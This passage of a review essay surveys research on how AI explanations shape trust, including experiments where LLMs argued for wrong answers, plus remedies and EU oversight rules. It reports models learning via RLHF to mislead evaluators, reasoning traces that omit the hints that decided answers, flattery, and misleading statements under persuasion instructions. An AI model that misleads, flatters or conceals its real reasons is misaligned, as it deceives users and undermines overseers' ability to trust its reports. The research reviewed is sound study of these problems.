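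Whatever its cause, the positive gap in medicine is worrying because lay people often ask AI about their health, and they trusted it slightly more in this subject when it was wrong. The gap is consistent with the experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which an LLM's explanations of wrong skin diagnoses lowered lay people's accuracy.

### Ranking 126 framings

The explanations varied in four ways. Each used one of seven modes of reasoning, such as an analogy or a series of steps, and one of three types of evidence: citations and statistics, equations and proofs, or general statements. The tone was neutral, flattering or empathetic, and the text was either plain or visually emphasized. Fan and colleagues ranked the resulting 126 framings (7 × 3 × 3 × 2) by their average trust miscalibration gap.

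The best framing had a gap of +0.91. But the analysis includes only 5,659 ratings of wrong answers, or about 45 per framing. With ratings as varied as these, the average for one framing has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Even if all 126 framings worked equally well, chance would probably put the highest about 0.7 points above the average and the lowest about 0.7 below. The ratings of right answers, only a third as many, add further uncertainty to each gap.

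Framings with equations or proofs have even less data. The researchers used them only for questions in mathematics and logic, so there were at most 826 ratings of wrong answers across 42 framings, or about 20 each. These framings are a third of the total but 15 of the 20 at the two ends of the ranking, with five in the top ten and all of the bottom ten. One would expect this pattern if small samples were producing many of the extreme results. The subject may also have contributed to the low rankings, because people trusted wrong answers in mathematics much less than right ones whatever the framing.

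Comparisons of one feature at a time are more reliable, since each draws on hundreds of ratings or more. In nearly every subject, explanations with citations or statistics earned more trust than general statements. A neutral tone generally did better than flattery or empathy. The researchers conclude that misleading explanations work best when they resemble expert communication. The citation result agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that LLMs became more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence.

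The experiment on tone measured how people rated explanations, while the experiment by Yazan and colleagues measured agreement and found that a warm chatbot made people more likely to agree with its wrong answers. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Someone may find "Great question!" out of place in an explanation of a physiology problem and rate the explanation lower without becoming less likely to accept the answer.

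### Education, age and earlier trust in AI

Fan and colleagues report that less educated people were among the most vulnerable. Their figures support a different description.

| Education | People | Trust when the answer was wrong | Trust when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 38 | 4.37 | 4.63 |
| Some college or associate degree | 73 | 4.54 | 4.73 |
| Bachelor's degree | 52 | 4.38 | 4.94 |
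| Master's degree | 35 | 4.38 | 4.97 |
| Doctoral or professional degree | 7 | 4.34 | 4.85 |

Trust in wrong answers was almost the same at every level of education. People who had only finished high school rated them 4.37, and people with doctoral or professional degrees rated them 4.34. People with degrees were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because they trusted the right ones more. The doctoral group is too small to say much about.

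The paper reports a similar pattern for age. Among people aged 18 to 24, the difference between right and wrong answers was 0.14 points, compared with about 0.5 to 0.6 for those aged 25 to 64. It was 1.07 for people aged 65 or older, but that group had only five people. Since the researchers recruited partly at a university, many of the youngest participants may have been students who had not yet finished a degree. If so, the results for age and education partly describe the same people.

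The researchers use a different standard of vulnerability for people's earlier trust in AI. They describe those who strongly trusted AI as especially vulnerable because they rated wrong answers fairly high, at 4.61. But this group rated right answers 5.78, and the gap between the two ratings was the largest of any trust group. It would therefore count as the least vulnerable by the standard the researchers applied to education. The group had only about five people, so neither conclusion is secure. The larger group who "somewhat" trusted AI rated wrong answers 4.80, compared with 3.86 among those who somewhat distrusted it, so general trust in AI does seem to carry over to its mistakes.

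Repeated exposure to wrong answers made people only slightly more wary. Trust fell by about 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 points over the whole survey. The paper also reports that trust fell further after a series of "detected" attacks, but the researchers counted a wrong answer as detected whenever someone rated it 3 or lower. A person who gives low ratings to everything would therefore appear to detect one attack after another, and would probably give the next answer a low rating too, even if they had learned nothing from the earlier questions.

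## How persuasive explanations can make an untrustworthy system look reliable

The experiments with deliberately misleading explanations tested people in a single session, so they can't show whether anyone would keep trusting a bad system in ordinary use. The argument that people would do so has four premises:

1. Developers can make an explanation more convincing without making the system more reliable.
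2. Many users cannot check the system's answers, or do not.
3. Whoever deploys the system chooses its explanations, and may gain from users' trust.
4. Experience with the system does not correct that trust in time.

If all four are true of a system, its explanations can lead people to trust it more than it deserves. Each is true only in some settings.

### Good arguments for wrong answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM has to be right to be persuasive. People answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question the person had been unsure of, and the LLM always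 disagreed with them. People adopted its answer 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The truth is sometimes easier to defend than a falsehood. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it abandoned its position in 54% of conversations. Across all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, when an LLM disagreed with someone, it won the person over 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% of the time when arguing for a falsehood.

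However, this advantage depended on how sure people were. The researchers estimate it at about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% confident in their first answer, but only one point for those who were 50% confident. If that is right, the truth helps least where people most need advice. The analysis was exploratory, so the pattern needs to be tested again. Newer models may also be harder to catch out. GPT-5 did not abandon its position in any of 702 conversations in the fourth experiment, although the researchers had by then dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 gave up most often.

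### How often people question an answer

In the chatbot conversations that Biswas and Lin examined, users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation 368,644 times. They visibly questioned the answer in 28.7% of these replies, by asking for evidence or confirmation or by disputing it, and carried on without doing so in the rest.

People will have checked some of the other 71% of answers elsewhere without mentioning it, and some answers, such as a suggested wording for an email, hardly need checking. An LLM sorted the replies, and nobody measured how many questioning replies it missed. But the 28.7% also includes weak checks, such as asking "Are you sure?", which relies on the same system that made the claim.

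Questioning also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least about 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than when they wanted help with writing (5%), perhaps because users can easily see when a fix for a computer problem doesn't work. Users tended to question answers more often when the answers invoked research or experts, which is some evidence against the idea that such phrases make people less critical. But users may be more sceptical about the topics on which chatbots cite authorities.

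*Progressive Disclosure* (2018) describes tests of a program that scored the mood of a piece of writing and coloured each word to show its contribution. Users began with simple ideas of how the program worked and examined those ideas only when the colours contradicted them. This partly supports the argument that people don't need to check everything as long as they check when something looks wrong. However, some users thought worse of the program after checking, even where it was objectively correct.

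So an explanation can expose a system to criticism, but people looked closely because they were surprised, and errors are not always surprising. An explanation that matches what the user already believes will not prompt a check, even if the answer is wrong. More information may not help either. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) cites earlier research in which too much information made people worse at noticing and correcting a system's errors.

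### Who benefits from the explanation

Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. He lists eight purposes that transparency can serve. Six of them, such as helping a developer find faults or letting someone contest a refused loan, broadly benefit society if the explanations are faithful. The other two are making users comfortable enough to keep using a system and leading them to take some action, such as buying a product. Explanations with these two purposes are addressed to the user but benefit the company that deployed the system.

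Companies also have reasons to make their systems trustworthy. A bad product can lose customers, and a court may hold the company responsible for what its chatbot says. But these pressures work only when someone notices the failure and traces it to the AI. A person who takes a chatbot's poor career advice may never learn that better advice would have led to a better job.

Weller points out that there may be many faithful explanations, so the company deploying the system can choose whichever serves its purposes without lying. Suppose a lender's AI refused an applicant partly because of her income and partly because of her postcode. "Your income was too low for this loan" could be true but incomplete, and it would attract far less criticism than an explanation that mentioned the postcode.

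### Whether experience corrects trust

Jones and colleagues designed their experiments mainly to test whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant. In the first four conversations, the LLM argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it disagreed with the person. Some people learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

The table shows how often people adopted the LLM's answer in the fifth conversation. The first two experiments had 123 and 128 students. The third had 420. About half of them had conversations, and the rest saw only a one-line hint.

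| Final question | Correct answers shown? | LLM always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure of (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure of (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the person was sure of and had right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the person was sure of and had right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

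People who saw the correct answers relied much less on the always-wrong LLM than on the always-right one. Among people who didn't see them, the difference in reliance (38% versus 48%) could be due to chance.

The 61% in the first row is less alarming because people were very unsure of those questions, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. When people were sure of their answer and had seen the LLM's mistakes, only 21% switched, which was not reliably more than chance.

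People became much warier after only four conversations with feedback, which gives an optimist a good reply to the fourth premise. But ordinary users rarely get such quick and clear feedback. Jones and colleagues note that financial or dietary advice may take a long time to show results, that a failed job application has many possible causes, and that nothing may ever settle a question about a personal relationship.

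The delay matters even if people learn from every mistake they see. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20% of cases and its user finds out the truth in 10% of cases, chosen at random (both figures are invented). She will discover a mistake about once every 50 cases, and in those 50 cases the AI will have given her about ten wrong answers.

However, the experiments probably understate what people can learn without feedback. In the first four conversations, every LLM agreed with the person twice and disagreed twice, and people had been about equally sure of all four answers. They therefore couldn't use agreement to distinguish the always-right LLM, which agreed with their correct answers, from the always-wrong one, which agreed with their incorrect answers. Outside the laboratory, people who know a subject are usually right about it, so a bad assistant would contradict them more often than a good one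 would.

People also noticed some errors without acting on them. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong LLM as making incorrect statements more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed it just as much. Even with feedback, people rated the reliability of an LLM that had been right only half the time in the first four conversations at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for one that had always been right.

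### Explanations designed to mislead

Companies could exploit these effects on purpose. Weller warned that a deployer might use an empty explanation "as a psychological tool to soothe users". This warning has weaker support than his point about selecting among true explanations, because he based it on the copier study and quoted only its results for small favours.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, give a longer list of possible tricks. They took five known types of dark pattern, which are interfaces that deceive users for someone else's benefit, and imagined how each could apply to explanations. An explanation could run to many pages of technical language so that nobody reads it. A shop could refuse to say why it recommends a product until the customer has ordered it. An explanation could use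 the phrase "factors such as" to list a few harmless factors and omit another one, the user's relationship status.

Many of these tricks would do little to make a system look reliable. Chromik and colleagues expect some to annoy people and turn them against explanations altogether. The vague list of factors is more dangerous because it is accurate but gives no hint of what it leaves out. All the examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how common such designs are. The researchers doubt that a legal duty to explain would prevent them, and compare the likely result to the cookie settings on ad-funded websites.

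*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) adds that a company could combine explanations with data about how users misunderstand algorithms. It compares this to social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving them access to sensitive data.

Even an honest designer has to choose between accuracy and appeal. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, calls an explanation "descriptive" if it matches the system as closely as its form allows, and "persuasive" if it gives up some of that accuracy to suit the user. By this definition, a decision tree cut from 40 levels of questions to 10 is persuasive, even if the designer only wanted to make it easier to follow.

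Herman also proposes a way to put a number on one kind of appeal, which is how well an explanation fits what the user already expects:

*C* × Σ(*u* − *e*)²

Here *u* is the user's expected prediction for a case, *e* is the prediction the explanation implies, and the sum covers all cases. *C* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much users trust their own judgement over the explanation. A smaller total means a better fit.

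Suppose designers add this to the squared error between the explanation and the system, then choose the explanation with the smallest total. If the system estimates an applicant's risk of default at 20%, and a loan officer with complete confidence in her own judgement (*C* = 1) expects 60%, the chosen explanation implies a risk of 40%. The officer would find it easier to accept than the truth, but it would mislead her about the system. Herman wanted to make this compromise explicit so that designers could control it.

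### Misleading explanations that nobody intended

The same compromise can happen unintentionally. In *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), Ehsan and Riedl introduced the term "explainability pitfalls" for harmful effects of explanations that occur without any intent to manipulate users. For example, a developer might display a robot's internal numbers for transparency, but the numbers might impress people who can't interpret them, as they impressed both AI students and novices in the experiment with food-fetching robots.

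Researchers may also favour misleading explanations by accident when they let users judge them. Herman argues that people trust and understand a system better when it matches their expectations, so an explanation that matches a mistaken expectation can be rated above a more faithful one. If journals then publish mainly the methods that score well, other researchers will copy them. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) repeats this warning and notes that the most accurate explanations are hard for people to interpret.

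Developers of LLMs do something similar on a much larger scale when they train a model on human approval. People compare or rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Approval can rise because the model is right more often, but also because its wrong answers are more convincing. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones (invented figures). Overall approval is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%. Raising accuracy to 80% would lift approval to 80%, but approval would rise just as much if accuracy stayed the same and the wrong answers became convincing enough for raters to approve 65% of them.

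Wen and colleagues found the second kind of improvement in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this training. It made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which human evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. The models are now old and the evaluators had only a few minutes to judge each answer, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how serious it is in current systems.

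Later experiments suggest that people still rate AI systems highly for the wrong reasons. For instance, Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher quality ratings to an AI that took their side. In Jones and colleagues' study, people were also more likely to end up agreeing with an LLM that had flattered them in its first message, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they can't say whether it caused the agreement.

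Developers can apparently reduce flattery. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%. But when the researchers told each model to defend a wrong answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 66%. The second comparison is less certain because human coders often disagreed about what counted as misleading. Both models were following instructions to persuade, so these figures don't measure how they behave by default.

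### Whether LLMs give their real reasons

An LLM trained to give convincing reasons may not give the ones that produced its answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

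Newer models have replaced both, and hints are only one kind of influence, so the figures don't estimate how often LLM explanations are faithful in general. But they do show that a detailed chain of reasoning can leave out something that decided the answer. Researchers have also shown that a developer can build a system that passes an audit of its explanations while hiding what drives its decisions.

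Even a reader who checks the stated reasons can misjudge the answer. In one question, Jones and colleagues asked people whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would have the smoother surface. While arguing for the right answer, GPT-5 repeatedly got the scaled height of Mount Everest wrong, in one case giving 0.15 millimetres instead of about 0.04. A reader who caught the mistake might reasonably have rejected the correct answer.

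### When trust without an explanation is reasonable

Some researchers think people will have to trust AI systems they cannot fully understand. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue that explanations can fail even between honest, rational parties who communicate perfectly. They treat explaining as a search in which the explainer has to find a concept the other person also knows, then build from it to the new idea. Neither side knows in advance which concepts they share.

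If the explainer knows *N* concepts and shares *K* of them with the listener, finding a shared one takes *N*/(*K* + 1) attempts on average. An AI with 1,000 concepts would need about 10 attempts if it shared 99 of them with its user, and about 100 if it shared only nine. Each attempt takes time. If the two start with no idea how much they share, the chance that the next attempt will succeed falls from a half to about a third after one failure. Giving up can therefore be rational even when a shared concept exists. The user must then either reject advice that may be valuable or take it on trust.

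This mathematical model, which uses no data, shows that explanations will sometimes fail, a weaker claim than the word "inevitable" suggests. It also leaves out a common way around the problem. A user may be able to check an answer without understanding how the AI reached it, for instance by testing code the AI has written. Truong and colleagues regard trust as an inferior substitute, because people can't adapt or pass on knowledge they have merely accepted. They also worry that an LLM could use glib explanations to win trust, and that its users would then demand fewer explanations.

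Truong and colleagues recommend that people who can't check for themselves base their trust on a verified track record in a specific field, as they do with calculators. Weller makes a similar argument about self-driving cars. If a car passes demanding safety tests and accidents are extremely rare, he thinks it may be sensible to use it without full transparency, since a more transparent car that killed more people would be worse.

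A good record can also mislead people, who may keep relying on a system after it starts to fail. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants had been 95% confident, on average, of the correct answer to the final question. After seeing the LLM proved right four times, 67% of them switched to its wrong answer. Four successes are too few to justify such deference, and a longer record would justify it only while the system and its tasks stayed the same.

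Persuading people to trust a reliable system can still be legitimate. Suppose a hospital has tested an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found it catches cases the nurses miss, but the nurses ignore it. The hospital could fairly present the results in a clear chart and ask a respected doctor who has examined them to explain why they matter. The chart should include the alarm's mistakes, so that the nurses know when to doubt it. This passes the causal test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, because worse results would have made the chart less favorable and the doctor less enthusiastic. It also passes Weller's test, because it benefits the patients as well as the company that sells the alarm.

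Inventing a simple story about how the alarm works would be wrong even if it led the nurses to better decisions. If a software update later made the alarm unreliable, the story would sound just as convincing.

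## Ways to reduce unwarranted trust

A remedy for unwarranted trust works if people follow wrong AI advice less often without giving up much of the right advice. A warning that makes people trust AI less may lead them to reject good advice as often as bad, which replaces one kind of mistake with another. Most experiments in this field are not careful enough to show whether a remedy works.

### A test that separates persuading from informing

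The experiment needs at least three groups who see the same advice, one with no explanation, one with a placebic explanation and one with the real explanation. Some of the advice must be wrong, preferably on cases where other participants get correct advice, because otherwise the wrong advice may fall on harder cases. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by preparing both a correct and an incorrect response to each of their 12 questions.

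Invented results show what the placebic group adds.

| Invented figures | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| With a placebic explanation | 78% | 49% | 29 points |
| With the real explanation | 82% | 45% | 37 points |

Compared with advice alone, the real explanation makes people follow right advice 12 points more often and wrong advice 5 points more often. A placebic explanation, which gives no real reasons, raises reliance by 8 points for right advice and 9 for wrong advice, so the harm comes from the mere presence of an explanation. The content of the real explanation adds 4 points for right advice and removes 4 for wrong advice. The designers should therefore keep the content and look for a less impressive way to present it.

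Detecting such differences takes a lot of data. With figures like these, each group would need roughly 700 decisions on right advice and 700 on wrong advice for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the gap. If each person judges 20 cases and the AI is wrong on half, that means at least 70 people per group. Detecting a five-point difference would take four times as many people.

Fan and colleagues propose defences against misleading explanations but do not test them. Researchers who test ways to reduce unwarranted trust should record people's decisions as well as their ratings, because the two can differ. They should also report results for correct and incorrect advice separately, because when an AI is mostly accurate, an average can hide the harm from its wrong advice. Even a good test of this kind can't show whether an explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its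 answer.

### Whether explanations expose errors

Explanations are themselves supposed to reduce unwarranted trust, because people who see an AI's reasons can catch the bad ones. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 218 people who read six job applicants' CVs and rated how well each applicant suited a job. An algorithm scored each applicant either accurately, judged by the ratings of six graduate students in a pilot study, or 40% too low.

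Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. For example, one chart showed a strong negative effect for a grade that was above average according to the CV. The researchers expected such contradictions to reveal the errors.

People reacted to the errors, moving an average of 27 points away from inaccurate scores and 15 from accurate ones. But the explanations did not make the inaccurate scores seem more surprising. People who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, while the explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate. The explanations also raised people's sense of understanding the algorithm from 2.6 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Trust ratings were about the same with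 and without explanations, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the harm.

The harmful effect comes from an exploratory analysis, and the evidence for it is weaker than reported. The paper gives *p* < 0.001, but its test statistic corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.007. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that simply having an explanation convinced people. However, the biased bars also gave people specific reasons to accept a low score, and without a group that received placebic explanations, the experiment can't show which of the two convinced them.

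### Deciding before seeing the answer

Participants in Hunsicker and colleagues' study saw the CV and the algorithm's score on the same page. The score may have acted as an anchor, a starting number that people stay too close to. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the score removes the anchor.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of forcing people to reflect when using an AI's suggestions. Participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs were most helpful to people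 with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

In later experiments by Sadeghi and colleagues, and by Spillner and colleagues on student dropouts, some people switched to wrong AI advice even after giving their own answer first. Neither experiment included a group that saw the AI's answer first, so answering first might still have reduced overreliance. Xu and colleagues compared the two orders among physicians, but their results were inconclusive.

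Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also has drawbacks. People who have already committed to an answer may reject good advice, and doing the whole task themselves loses much of the time the AI could have saved. The extra time may be worthwhile for diagnosing a suspicious mole but not for proofreading an email. A hurried user could also enter any answer just to see the AI's.

### Making answers cheap to check

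Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treated overreliance as partly a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they could gain. In their maze experiments, people relied less on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. Explanations made little difference when the maze was easy to solve.

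A simple version of this reasoning is that checking is worthwhile if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *e* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* is the loss from acting on the mistake and *c* is the effort of checking. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check catches 80% of mistakes and each uncaught mistake wastes an hour, checking saves 4.8 minutes on average, so a three-minute check is worth doing. But if a fluent explanation convinces the user that the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the same check seems to save about one minute, and she will skip it.

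An explanation can encourage checking by making it easier, or discourage it by making errors seem unlikely. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) provides some support for the second effect. In the study, non-experts assessed claims and an AI's verdicts on them, and could easily open the underlying evidence. People used the evidence in every condition, but less often when they also had a prose explanation. They did turn to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed, but this helps only if people can recognize bad explanations.

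The maze result may not carry over to ordinary chatbot answers. A person can check a highlighted path by eye, but checking a paragraph about a drug means finding and reading another source. Providing links is the usual way to reduce that effort for prose.

### Sources and visible inconsistencies

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of source links with 308 Americans, who answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly. Theta's answers came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both, and each person saw each format once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants were not told which answers were correct.

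| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the answer, they followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that tempt people to choose the wrong option. Adding only sources increased reliance on right answers by 6 points and reduced reliance on wrong ones by 10 points. Adding only an explanation increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. When people saw an explanation and sources together, they followed wrong answers about as often as when they saw neither.

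The best format depends on how accurate the AI is. Adding an explanation to the sources raised reliance on right answers by 6.5 points and on wrong ones by 8.7. If those effects stayed the same, showing sources alone would lead to more correct decisions only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, showing both would lead to more correct decisions, but users would also accept more of the AI's mistakes than with sources alone.

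Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still gave mostly wrong answers, but they were right more often (37%) than people who had sources and didn't open them (24%) or people without sources (about 20%). Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

The same experiment provides weaker evidence about inconsistencies. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, 83% when it was consistent and 73% when there was no explanation. The contradictions may therefore have done little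 more than cancel the explanations' persuasive effect.

With only three such questions, the difference could also come from the questions themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest that systems could highlight inconsistencies, but they did not test this. Inconsistencies may also become rarer as LLMs write more coherently, even when their answers are still wrong.

### Sources that don't support the claim

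Kim and colleagues used sources that were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so their results don't show what effect bad sources have. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested bad sources in an experiment with 4,927 people representative of American adults. Participants read Google AI's answers to questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. References increased participants' trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and links that were broken, invalid or made up had the same effect as valid ones.

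Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations were random links from other participants' questions. According to the paper's abstract, people trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though random citations increased trust less than valid ones. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

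People checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), and checking meant only hovering over a link to see its address. When they checked random citations, they rated their trust at 7.55 out of 10, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. This suggests that bad citations stop raising trust once people check them. But the comparison is weak, because people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check.

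Both experiments measured trust, but neither tested whether people made worse decisions. Developers could use software to remove links that don't support the claim. If the software worked, readers would have better reason to trust the remaining links.

### Stated uncertainty

An AI can also mark the parts of an answer it is least sure of. Li and Aral coloured low-confidence text orange for some participants, and for others they also coloured high-confidence text green. Both versions lowered trust, and orange alone lowered it more. No version used green alone, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of marking high-confidence text, although Li and Aral write in their abstract that highlighting reduces trust "whether that confidence is high or low".

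The drop in trust could be good or bad. Suppose an AI's statements are right 90% of the time, and it marks 60% of its false statements and 20% of its true ones as uncertain. A marked statement is then false 25% of the time, and an unmarked one about 5% of the time. Readers should check marked statements first, but they shouldn't reject them all, and they should trust unmarked statements more than they would if the AI marked nothing. Li and Aral's ratings covered whole answers, so they can't show whether people trusted marked and unmarked statements differently.

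Kim and colleagues mention earlier studies in which some ways of expressing an LLM's uncertainty improved reliance and others did not. Developers may be reluctant to use even a method that works, since a company that highlights its model's uncertainty could lose users to a competitor whose model sounds more confident.

### Teaching people to be more critical

Training could protect people from many systems at once, but knowing about a trick doesn't always stop it from working. Yang and colleagues found, for example, that truncated graph axes can mislead even people who know about them. Lessons in logic also wouldn't help people notice a false premise in a valid argument.

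Teaching people how AI works could increase their trust in it instead of reducing it. Li and Aral showed some participants Google's own explanation of its AI search, in which the company listed pros and cons but also claimed that high-quality web results reduce the system's errors. On average, the explanation had no effect on trust, but among people who had never used generative AI, it raised both trust and willingness to share the answers. A more critical text might have had a different effect.

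People with degrees or experience in the technology industry trusted AI answers more than others did, but references raised their trust less. This is some evidence that education helps people discount a superficial cue. But the researchers compared existing groups and did not teach anyone, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues gave 16 participants examples of critical prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. Participants answered three questions with ChatGPT's help, then tried again using critical prompts. Their final answers stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases and changed from wrong to right in the other three. In two of those three, ChatGPT had also switched to the right answer. Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

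The study is too small to show that such prompts don't work. But in 7 of the 11 cases where people answered correctly despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they had checked its sources. Teaching people to look for outside evidence may therefore be more useful than teaching them to question the same system again.

### Adapting explanations to the reader

AI explanations could be adapted to the user's expertise. A dermatologist assessing a mole might want to know which features led to the AI's diagnosis, while a lay person might learn more from seeing harmless moles and melanomas that share those features. Xu and colleagues found that lay people and physicians seemed to benefit most from different formats, which makes this kind of adaptation plausible. However, both groups saw the same formats, so the study did not test a system that adapts to its user.

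The main objection is that knowing what a reader can check also reveals what the reader can't. A system could use this to show an expert a careful argument and a novice an impressive one. The evidence on political persuasion is mildly reassuring, because personal information made LLMs only slightly more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. But that information covered people's opinions and backgrounds, and knowing the gaps in their knowledge might be more useful to a persuader.

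Developers could also cause this problem unintentionally by letting software choose whichever explanation leads users to accept the most advice. In the invented example of explanations A and B, the software would choose A, even though people make more correct decisions with B. To adapt explanations safely, developers need to know which advice was right, but in many uses they find out late or never.

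### The EU's rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses overreliance. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This category covers many uses of AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

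Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

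These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment. AI built into products such as medical devices forms a separate group. The Council of the EU's text of the amendment mentions delays in preparing the technical standards that would help providers comply.

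Standards matter because the Act doesn't specify how to measure effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognize automation bias. Recognizing the bias may not be enough to overcome it, as the failed training on truncated axes suggests. A regulator could instead ask providers to show how often overseers accept the system's right and wrong outputs under realistic conditions.

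A provider can meet a duty to explain with an explanation that makes errors harder to notice, so the duty alone does not ensure that trust is warranted. In recruitment, one of the high-risk uses, a provider might well offer recruiters bar charts like those that kept participants closer to inaccurate scores in Hunsicker and colleagues' study.
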